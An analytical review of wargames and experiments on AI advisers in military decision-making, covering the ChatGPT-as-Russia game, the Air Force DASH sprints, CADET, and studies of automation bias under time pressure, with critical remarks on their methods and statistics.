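*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University ran in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia. Its opponents were 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

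The game had five turns. In each, the countries submitted their own priorities and then had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they ran out of time, NATO took no action that turn, although individual countries could still act.

Some players said the speed of the AI's replies created "a persistent sense of pressure" and made them keep reassessing the risks. The AI's speed did not shorten their 30 minutes, but it may have removed the rest that players get while a human opponent is thinking.

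The sheer amount in each reply may have mattered as much as its speed. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded in five ways:

- It sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach.
- It protested to the UN Security Council.
- It banned exports of Arctic crude oil.
- It released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression.
- It began covert underwater operations to deter further attempts.

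The NATO players now had five problems to discuss in the same half hour, and they split over whether to press on or show restraint. A human team could have planned the same response, but would probably have taken longer. The effects of speed and volume can't be separated, because the game had no slower opponent for comparison. The organisers wanted to test whether the AI behaved like Russia, not to assess NATO's decisions.

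The deadline did not stop players from checking the AI's claims. The AI cited the 1974 SOLAS convention, a treaty on safety at sea, to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform. During play, the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. But players have good reason to doubt an enemy's legal claims, and they might examine the same claim less closely if it came from their own AI adviser.

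Players also struggled to understand the AI's moves, which can take people a long time to interpret even when the AI makes them in seconds. The AI was instructed to give a short rationale for each move, but not to explain why it had rejected the alternatives. The players said that this made it harder to plan a response. The Americans in RAND's game had been similarly puzzled by the one-ship blockade.

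Slow software can disrupt a game too. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes Global 21, the largest wargame the US Naval War College has held. More than 700 participants played for nine 20-hour days. The staff used AI to help analyse the game and detailed computer simulations to help adjudicate it. Turn-based games pause for adjudication, usually overnight. Complex simulations can take longer than those pauses and need human decisions while they run, which may force players to decide in real time.

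Global 21 dealt with this by having a few players make tactical decisions during adjudication. Compton and his co-authors also warn that designers may be tempted to set turn lengths to suit the software, for example when a model takes an hour to run. A director who shortens a turn because the AI adviser is quick makes the same mistake.

### The limits of one or two runs

None of the games in this section repeated its crisis often enough to separate the effect of AI from that of the particular players. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard this is even with a baseline. The researchers adapted a commercial board game about fighting between small American and Russian forces. Participants played one game as a baseline and one with AI-enabled vehicles. As the players discussed the vehicles'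 strengths and weaknesses, they changed how they used them, often sending them out as bait. Any difference between the two games could therefore have come from the AI, luck or what the players had learned.

Adding players to a single game doesn't give researchers more outcomes to compare. Global 21 had more than 700 participants but produced only one course of events. Turn Zero describes one or two runs as normal, which leaves little room for comparison. The Stanford-led *Human vs. Machine* (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for a crisis game, but it compared their choices with those of language models.

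Extra runs also help little when two things change at once. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks in 2026 suspected that AI escalation depends on the goals a game sets. They ran three cases a few times each, with no specified goals and a free choice of moves instead of a menu. Because an earlier study's setup differed in both ways, they could not tell which change had mattered. A wargame that introduced an AI adviser and shortened the turns at the same time would have the same problem.

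A single game can still show that something is possible. Wong cites the economist and wargamer Thomas Schelling, who said that even very intelligent people can't list the things that have never occurred to them. Her own team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but their game went on to include human deaths. One committee at George Mason showed that nine experienced people can overlook an evacuation plan in 30 minutes. Measuring how often this happens would take many committees. Testing whether a list of options helps more when it arrives after 20 seconds than after ten minutes would take a second set of committees, given the same list after a different delay.

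## Timed trials of planning software against human staff

People's work with and without AI is easier to compare when the task is smaller than a whole crisis. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that timed military crews on simulated battle problems, first unaided and then with AI tools. The results show a good deal about how quickly software can produce plans, but much less about how people chose among them.

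### How the sprints worked

The crews were air battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) reports that each two-week sprint dealt with a single kind of decision. The crews first ran a scenario with their usual tools while software developers watched. The developers then wrote AI tools for that decision and tested them with the crews in practice runs. DefenseScoop also reports that the Air Force's model of command contains 52 such decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management.

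| Sprint | Decision | Crews | Main published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What could and should we do about this unit, ship or aircraft? | US, Canadian | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available weapon is best for this target? | US | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times more options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which sequence of actions would achieve the commander's aim? | US, Canadian, British | Plans in under a minute; 97% viable for the best system, 48% for people |

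The Air Force compared speed, the number of solutions and their quality, meaning the share judged valid or, in DASH 3, "viable and tactically valid". In the official accounts of DASH 1 and DASH 3, Deb Henley does not say who judged the plans, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. These details could affect the scores, because whether a plan would work in an invented scenario is largely a matter of professional opinion.

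DASH 1 is the most relevant to deliberation because its main result was the time that people and software together took to decide. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that this time fell seven-fold on average, with errors on par with those of people. But the crews always worked unaided first. By the time they had the tools, they had practised on a similar scenario and had been giving the developers feedback on the software. Practice may explain part of the gain, though probably not all of it. The Air Force could have checked by having another crew work through both scenarios without the tools.

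### Six thousand options in an hour

In DASH 2, six companies and one military team built software to choose weapons. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the event, part of which its reporter watched. When an order to deal with a target arrived, the software produced a ranked list of available weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. One solution might combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link. A participant said the process took about 10 minutes without AI.

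According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 options per problem. Ten seconds is barely enough to read an option, let alone check whether the aircraft has enough fuel, but even at that pace a person would need 50 minutes for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20. Twenty problems in an hour leave three minutes for each, so the formula for time pressure gives 0.94 for a person trying to read every option, close to the maximum of 1.

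A battle manager could read only the top three of the 300 options and have a full minute for each. The manager would then have to trust the ranking, and might miss a better plan further down the list without knowing it.

The top of the list may also contain mistakes. One company's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the Department of War said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. If errors were random, at least one of the top three options would be invalid about two times in three at 70% validity, and about one time in four at 90%. A good ranking would move bad options down the list, but a mistake that affects many options at once could put several of them at the top, and comparing those options with one another wouldn't reveal it.

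Still, longer lists can help people who don't know all the possibilities. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. One option of a different kind would help a player like that more than hundreds of variations on his first idea.

### A general's caution

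Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the Air Force team behind DASH, was more cautious about the second sprint. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced 10 in roughly eight seconds. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and he expected that people would need to check them for the foreseeable future.

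In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The plan might look complete, with a suitable aircraft and a weapon within range, and still fail because the sensor can't detect the target through the cloud. Someone who thinks of the weather can catch the mistake in seconds, but hurried reviewers tend to check what is on the screen, and the cloud isn't shown there.

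Claude said that two weeks had not been long enough to build in all the checks. The commander of the centre that hosted the sprints gave DefenseScoop another reason: the Air Force had supplied no weather data in some experiments. Both problems are fixable. An AI adviser in the blockade game could make the same kind of mistake by recommending the southern port because nobody had entered the fishermen's report of mines.

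According to the official announcement, published shortly before Claude spoke, the software was as accurate as people. This is compatible with Claude's account, because people's plans often fail too, so software can match their accuracy and still propose plans that wouldn't work. The two accounts differ mainly on what to do with the extra options. In the announcement, Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, welcomed the chance to carry out several attacks at once. Claude wanted someone to check that each plan was viable, which would use up some of the time saved.

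The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Cutting the wait from 16 minutes to eight seconds makes it 120 times shorter, while Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Officials may have measured different stages of the work. For a player with a deadline, the useful figure would be the time from receiving a problem to making a decision, including any checking.

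Another general, Luke Cropsey, suggested keeping the software's tasks narrow so that operators have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can notice when it seems wrong (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Choosing one weapon for one target may be narrow enough. DASH 3 required plans involving aircraft, ships, satellites and jamming, which are much harder to judge by intuition.

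### The best machine and the typical human

The problems in DASH 3 included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that machines generated plans in under a minute and up to 90% faster than traditional methods, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

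The machines were much faster, but the two descriptions of their speed don't quite match. Going from 19 minutes to less than a minute would cut the time by about 95% or more, which is above the reported "up to 90%". The 90% figure may use a different baseline or include some human work, but Henley does not explain it.

A bigger problem is that the quality comparison sets the best tool against typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, and Henley gives a score for only the best. If the other six did much worse, an average tool might have been no better than the people. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would score highest by chance. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

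Ohlund listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them one hour for problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company behind the 97% score had reformatted all the data so that its software could use it, and the "under one minute" figure excludes that preparation.

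These caveats make 48% a poor estimate of how well experienced staff plan in familiar conditions. It may better reflect how people cope with an unfamiliar crisis and a deadline, as many wargames require. But the Air Force published no score for the same crews with more time, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to hurry rather than inexperience.

On these results, a hurried planner who approved the best system's plan unread would end up with a viable plan 97% of the time, twice as often as one who planned alone. But a viable plan can still be the wrong choice. In the blockade game, both ports might be reachable, and the blue team would still have to decide how much danger to accept for the civilian crews. The planner would also need to know beforehand which of the seven systems was best.

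The crews seem to have treated the plans as drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The machine's planning time doesn't include the time people need to finish the other 20%. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

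An Army brigade that trained at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026 found AI useful for other work but had its staff develop courses of action. One of its officers told Breaking Defense (2026) that large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. The DASH 3 results are evidence against ruling out all AI planning, since software built for the task can handle routes, fuel and timing. But they don't show that a general-purpose language model would have worked as well for the brigade.

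A May 2026 follow-up, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, describes how the Air Force linked three AI tools that identified objects, matched them with weapons or other resources, and generated plans. An air battle manager said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. At roughly 10 minutes per task, people were probably still doing a good deal of work between the tools' outputs. He said the team used the time it saved to take on more tasks, though the Air Force was still analysing the data.

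### CADET at Fort Leavenworth

By 2002, the US Army had tried out a much earlier planning aid, CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool). *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) explains how it worked. A human commander first sketched a plan of the main moves, typically two to 20 tasks. CADET expanded these into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses. For each action, it looked for a likely enemy reaction and a response to that reaction, then stopped, because anything further ahead was too uncertain to be useful.

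CADET took about 20 seconds on a laptop to produce a plan, which the user then spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing and changing. A human staff usually needed two to eight hours. If the plan broke a constraint, for example because a unit would arrive too late, CADET completed it anyway and highlighted the problem. Users often found a way round such problems or accepted the risk, for reasons the software couldn't take into account.

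At Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, the Army gave the same planning tasks to two teams of eight officers with 11 to 23 years of service. One team worked by hand, and the other used a set of decision aids that included CADET. The aided team finished much faster, and its plans were of comparable quality. The organisers had worried that the software would make officers plan by the book and become predictable, but they saw no sign of a "cookbook approach". Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, concluded that the experiment had dispelled concerns about creativity. One team per method is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as Kott had helped to develop CADET.

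CADET's division of labour may also partly explain the result. The officers had to think of the basic plan before the software filled in the details, so it could not anchor them to its own strategy. The tools in DASH 3 proposed the course of action itself, so the Leavenworth trial offers little reassurance about them.

In a separate CADET experiment, nine judges, all serving or recently retired officers, each graded four plans without knowing whether people or CADET had produced them. The researchers added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's plans and tidied some of the human ones to disguise their origin. CADET's plans scored 4.2 out of 10 on average and the human plans 4.4, a difference well within the range of chance. But the grades varied so much that an experiment of this size would probably have missed a real difference of one point.

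Planning with CADET took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, compared with an estimated 16 for a human staff. Kott and colleagues call this almost two orders of magnitude faster, but the difference is a factor of 40. The software ran for less than two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing each plan, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.4 hours.

Kott and colleagues also observed that users could watch CADET build a plan about 10 tasks at a time and step in along the way, but typically did this only a few times before they grew confident in the system and asked for the complete plan at once. Users also had trouble understanding the finished plans, even though CADET presented them in the Army's standard table. Kott and colleagues suggest that people can use the table as shorthand for their own thinking but have trouble following someone else's thinking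 from it. If so, players will still need extra time to study a finished plan, even in a familiar format.

### What the trials left unmeasured

None of these trials tested the software at a slower speed. DASH compared fast software with no software, so any change in the crews' behaviour could have come from the content of the advice instead of its speed.

The published results also omit how long people considered each option. A battle manager who decides in two minutes might have spent the whole time on one plan or looked at 12 for 10 seconds each. Air Force researchers collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the U.S. Department of War released no figures. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later sprint, an official describes software that measured each trial as it happened but does not give the measurements.

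The results also don't show whether people caught the bad options. If a crew received 20 recommendations, six of them invalid, the software's validity would be 70% whether the crew rejected all six or approved them. Measures of reliance are designed to detect this difference. Similarly, the retired officer who reviewed CADET's plans changed no more than 2 or 3% of the entries, but the plans may have needed few corrections, or he may have missed some.

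The published findings don't cover whether people could explain their choices. Since the DASH 2 software often supplied reasons, a good test would be to ask people a question it hadn't answered, such as which weapon they would choose if the clouds cleared.

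## Military decision tasks with a countdown

Two experiments examined individuals' responses to advice during a timed military task more closely than the Air Force trials did. In one, players of a small naval game had 30 seconds to respond to two AI advisers. In the other, West Point cadets and members of the public had 10 seconds or less to identify an aircraft, and then saw an adviser's opinion. Neither experiment tested the same advice without a time limit, so both are better evidence of how people treat advice in a fast task than of how the speed affects them.

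### Five aircraft and two advisers

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, describe a naval game they built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The player commands an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against a scripted enemy carrier group. A game lasts up to seven minutes and ends early if either carrier loses all its health. Players score by damaging the enemy's carrier while protecting their own.

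Once a minute, each adviser sends the player a chat message. DefenseAI recommends how many aircraft should protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommends how many should attack the enemy's. The player has 30 seconds to type in a decision while the fighting continues. Software flies the aircraft and picks their targets.

An aircraft can stay in action for only two minutes and can't fly again afterwards. A player who launches all five at the start will therefore have nothing in the air for more than half the game. Neither adviser can see the other's part of the sea, so only the player can weigh the danger to one carrier against the chance to damage the other.

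The advisers learned by trial and error in simulated games without human players. Parakh and Feigh used fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a weak enemy. Even the fully trained advisers were imperfect. DefenseAI tended to send defenders out immediately and together, although players scored best when they sent them late and a few at a time, so a good player had to work out when to ignore the advice.

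Of the 26 players, 13 also saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score was based on the probability that the adviser's decision rule gave to the recommended move, so it showed how strongly the adviser favoured that move over the alternatives, not how often such moves succeed. A poorly trained adviser can give a bad move a high score. Parakh and Feigh don't report whether the players who saw the scores behaved differently from those who didn't, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a designer should hide them.

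Thirty video game players aged 18 to 39 took part. The analysis covers 26, because three had played six identical games and one had used the interface incorrectly. Each played two practice games and six test games in a session of 60 to 75 minutes, and earned $15 to $25 depending on the results. Each player made up to 42 timed decisions.

Parakh and Feigh recorded how long each decision took. They also asked players whether 30 seconds was too short, reasonable or more than enough, and how mentally demanding the decisions were. They report none of these results. A player who needed 45 seconds to read both messages, look over both carriers and decide would have been under a time pressure of 0.33, while one who needed 20 seconds would have had time to spare. Without the decision times, readers can't tell which case was typical. Parakh and Feigh also don't report how often players accepted the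 advice, so readers can't tell how common automation bias was.

### What players changed after losing

Parakh and Feigh classified each player's whole game as one of six strategies rather than analysing single decisions. The classification depended on how the player divided the aircraft and, for balanced strategies, on when the defenders launched.

| Strategy | How the player used the aircraft | Connection with the advice or the score |
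|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | Mostly to attack | |
| Balanced, patient defence | Defenders sent late, a few at a time | Highest scores |
| Balanced, mixed defence | Defenders sent late together, or at once but gradually | |
| Balanced, prompt defence | Defenders sent at once and together | What DefenseAI recommended |
| Loss-averse | Mostly to defend | |
| Erratic | Defenders sent when no enemy was near | |

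For balanced strategies, a separate label recorded whether the player attacked early, as OffenseAI recommended, or late. Parakh and Feigh then looked at how each player's strategy changed from one game to the next. They counted a game as good if the final screen showed a score of at least 1 and as bad if it showed 0. The screen also showed 0 when the player's real score was negative.

Players changed their strategy more after bad games, especially if they had been attacking heavily or defending promptly. Those who already played cautiously mostly stayed cautious. Players moved towards caution more after heavy losses (scores of −4 or worse) than after big wins. This difference was just significant (p = 0.043), and it was not significant when milder results were included (p = 0.135). Some movement towards caution would happen anyway, because a player who loses with the riskiest strategy can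 only repeat it or become more cautious.

Parakh and Feigh's main claim is that players blamed the wrong adviser. They argue that the timing of the defence had the larger effect on scores, so a losing player should have stopped following DefenseAI's advice to launch defenders at once. Players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead, against OffenseAI's advice. Parakh and Feigh attribute this to the difficulty of working out which of many earlier decisions had caused a loss.

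A team in a wargame could easily face the same difficulty, because a single result at the end of a turn doesn't show which recommendation was bad. If the blue team in the blockade game had one AI adviser for routes and another for escorts, and lost two ships to mines, it might stop listening to the escort adviser when the route was at fault.

But the players' moves are weak evidence of which adviser they blamed. Attack and defence used the same five aircraft, so a player who distrusted DefenseAI could have delayed an attack to keep more aircraft back to protect the carrier. After every game, Parakh and Feigh asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether either had given a completely wrong suggestion. The answers would be much more direct evidence, but they have not been analysed.

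The statistical test also seems to have a problem. One version covers pairs of consecutive games in which players kept to balanced strategies, and the counts behind it can be calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. For early attacks in bad games, the coefficient of 2.0794 corresponds to an average count of 8 (e^2.0794), and the standard error of 0.25 corresponds to a total of 16 (1 ÷ 0.25²). This implies two counts, presumably the players who attacked early again in the next game and those who switched to attacking late. The same arithmetic gives the other totals.

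| Timing of the attack | Games that ended well | Games that ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 16 |
| Late | 17 | 6 |

If this reconstruction is right, the test measured how common each timing was, not how often players abandoned it. The totals show that two-thirds of the games with early attacks ended badly, compared with about a quarter of those with late attacks, so players who delayed their attack after a loss may have been correcting a real mistake. Some of this difference could be due to the difficulty of the games, but the pattern still greatly weakens the case that players misplaced blame.

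The 30-second limit may have had little to do with these results, because players changed strategy between games, after they had seen their score and filled in a questionnaire, when no enemy aircraft were approaching. Time pressure during the game could still have left them with a poorer memory of what went wrong. An experiment could test this by giving some players two minutes per decision, with the action paused, and checking whether they identify the faulty adviser more often.

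### Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds

An advantage of the aircraft task is that every piece of advice is either right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn first used it in a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared 236 cadets with the 702 earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

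Everyone began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, followed by ten real rounds. In an easier round, a cadet might see a partly hidden aircraft and a guide to the features of friendly and enemy planes. The cadet has 10 seconds to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail, and might correctly answer "friendly".

On the next screen, the cadet reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy and "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions. The cadet is reminded of the first answer and asked for a final one. A cadet who switches to "enemy" has shown automation bias, because the visible features were enough to show that the AI was wrong.

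The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice: whether it was attributed to an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was described as fully trained or still in training, and whether the advice was right. No algorithm examined the pictures, and the "fully trained" adviser was wrong as often as the one still in training. In some rounds, participants read that their team could not reach them, and had no chance to revise their answer.

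In the last five rounds, the time limit fell to 7 seconds and one of the three features was completely hidden, so people could not always verify the answer. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds when they measured automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the limit as the time people had "to make an identification". The advice came after that identification, and neither paper mentions a limit on the final answer. The countdown may therefore have rushed people's first look at the aircraft but not their judgement of the advice. A blue team would be in a similar position if it had 10 minutes to study the island and unlimited time to consider the AI's convoy plan. Most worries about fast AI advisers concern the opposite situation, where the plan arrives quickly and the players have too little time to question it.

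### What the percentages count

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. These percentages are easy to misread because they seem to be shares of all trials, including both those with right advice and those with wrong advice.

Each person had five easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds included AI advice. For 236 cadets, that gives roughly 519 trials, close to the total of 516 that Kahn and colleagues use. The same calculation works for the public. Because the researchers randomized whether the advice was right, only about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, could have tested whether they would follow wrong advice.

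| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| As a share of trials with right advice (estimate) | 89% | 90% |

The regression in the same paper gives higher rates of automation bias, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, because it counts only trials with wrong advice. This roughly halves the number of trials and doubles the percentage. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The higher figures are more useful to a wargame designer because they measure how often players accept a bad recommendation when they receive one. On either measure, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

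The 45% figure for rejected advice needs more correction. Doubling it in the same way would mean that nearly nine in ten people rejected correct advice, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues probably counted everyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. But a cadet who correctly answers "friendly" and keeps that answer when the AI agrees has not rejected anything. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, so this must have happened often.

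The true rate of algorithm aversion in these trials is therefore unknown. To measure it, the researchers would have to count only the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They found no difference between cadets and the public on this measure, so the cadets' advantage was limited to resisting wrong advice.

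The experiment tested only one form of automation bias. People can also fail to act because a machine gave no warning. For example, a blue team might overlook the mines because its adviser never mentioned them. The aircraft task couldn't measure this, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps cadets judge when to trust an AI system, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on questions about AI. The earlier survey gave some reason to expect this knowledge to matter. In it, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. But switching can be right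 or wrong, so these figures don't measure automation bias directly.

In the comparison with cadets, those at West Point were significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. Neither knowledge of AI nor opinions about it significantly predicted who followed it, so the survey's questions about AI did not capture what protected the cadets.

The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. Even with no time limit, the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own first answer to an adviser's. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly and don't show how much effort someone put into the later rounds. The 236 cadets were also volunteers, out of 529 whom the course director had contacted, and earned a small course bonus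 for finishing.

The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all came from one American academy and 72% were men, while the public sample covered nine countries and 43% were men. The public answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That argument is reasonable for the first answer but less convincing for the second, which depends on how far a person believes an AI adviser, because many people had seen chatbots make confident-sounding mistakes by 2025.

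The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as "fully trained" (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made a negligible difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the description did not predict accuracy because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often. In a wargame, a confident introduction from the facilitator could make players trust a poor adviser in the same way.

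Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as good news about training, although the experiment did not train anyone and had no group of cadets who had not taken West Point's courses. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Unlike commanders, the cadets also had no staff to consult, no superior waiting for an answer and no ship to lose. Experience might make a senior officer better at spotting bad advice, or more willing to leave routine identifications to a machine. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with mid-career and senior officers, and with non-commissioned officers.

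### How often people obey the machine

A common fear about fast AI advice is that hurried people will simply do what the machine recommends. The 45% figure can't be strong evidence against this, because it includes so many people who already agreed with the advice. A better test is what people did when the adviser contradicted them.

The advice was right at random about half the time, so it contradicted people's first answers in about half of all trials, however good those answers were. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but their text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. If people switched only when an adviser disagreed with them, the higher rates imply that cadets switched in roughly 28% of disagreements and the public in roughly 46%. The lower rates would roughly halve both estimates.

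Even members of the public kept their own answer more often than not. This is good evidence against automatic obedience in a short task with a time limit, though the result combines AI and human advisers. It doesn't show that people were thinking carefully, because a person who keeps a first answer out of habit, without looking at the aircraft again, will resist good advice as well as bad. The crew of the USS Vincennes held to a mistaken identification under much greater stress.

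The harder rounds provide only weak evidence about time pressure. In the survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often in these rounds, by 3.5 percentage points with an AI adviser and 4.1 with a human one. People had less time, but they also saw less of the aircraft, and the harder rounds always came last. Relying more on advice is sensible when a wing or tail is hidden. The similar increase with human advisers also suggests that difficulty made people rely more on advice in general, rather than on AI in particular. Laboratory experiments that change only the time limit can separate these causes.

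*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

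The participants' scepticism in *Black Box Warfare* is hard to reconcile with the contested reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, but both could be true. People in an experiment know that researchers are studying their choices, and they face no consequences for refusing a recommendation. Staff in a real campaign may have superiors who count targets. The study's reported comparisons concern the stakes and the explanations, not the time available, so they don't show whether the same people would remain sceptical with a quota and a deadline.

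The aircraft task may also have protected people from bad advice by making everyone commit to an answer before seeing the adviser's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they can accept advice. Many AI advisers would instead give their recommendation before players had reached their own answer. For example, a blue team that receives a convoy plan 20 seconds into its turn has no plan of its own to compare with it.

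## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and AI advice

Laboratory researchers can change only the time limit of a task, which the researchers who ran the naval game and the aircraft task did not do. None of the laboratory experiments is a wargame. Participants worked alone, with no opponent, on logic puzzles, essays, medical images or computer programs. When a task has known answers, researchers can measure overreliance, the rate at which people accept wrong AI advice.

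### Prescriptions for sick aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people play doctors who treat aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. For example, one rule might be that brain fog causes low blood pressure, and another that low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. One medicine was best, a second worked but treated fewer symptoms, and the others were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. It always gave a short reason, which people could check against the rules.

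Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others chose a medicine first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these three arrangements. For people under time pressure, a timer counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, and those who answered before seeing the recommendation had another 20 seconds to reconsider. The numbers turned red at zero, but people could keep working.

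In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the person's final answer.

| Arrangement | Overreliance, untimed → timed | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
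| Advice with the puzzle | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Advice after own answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Mixture | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice with the puzzle (p = 0.008). Among people under time pressure, those who answered before seeing the advice overrelied 15 points less (p = 0.04) but took 14 seconds longer. The evidence is weaker that answering first protects people from the effect of the timer itself. Time pressure still raised overreliance by 8 points in that group, and the published standard errors suggest that the difference between the 8-point and 18-point increases could be due to chance. In the mixture group, overreliance fell slightly under time pressure.

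The percentages also overstate obedience. A person who chose the second-best medicine unaided, then saw the AI recommend the same one, counted as overreliant.

People hurried more than the timer required. Those who saw the advice immediately took 41 seconds on average, although they had 60 before the timer's numbers turned red. Similarly, the puzzle-solvers with a generous time limit left half their time unused.

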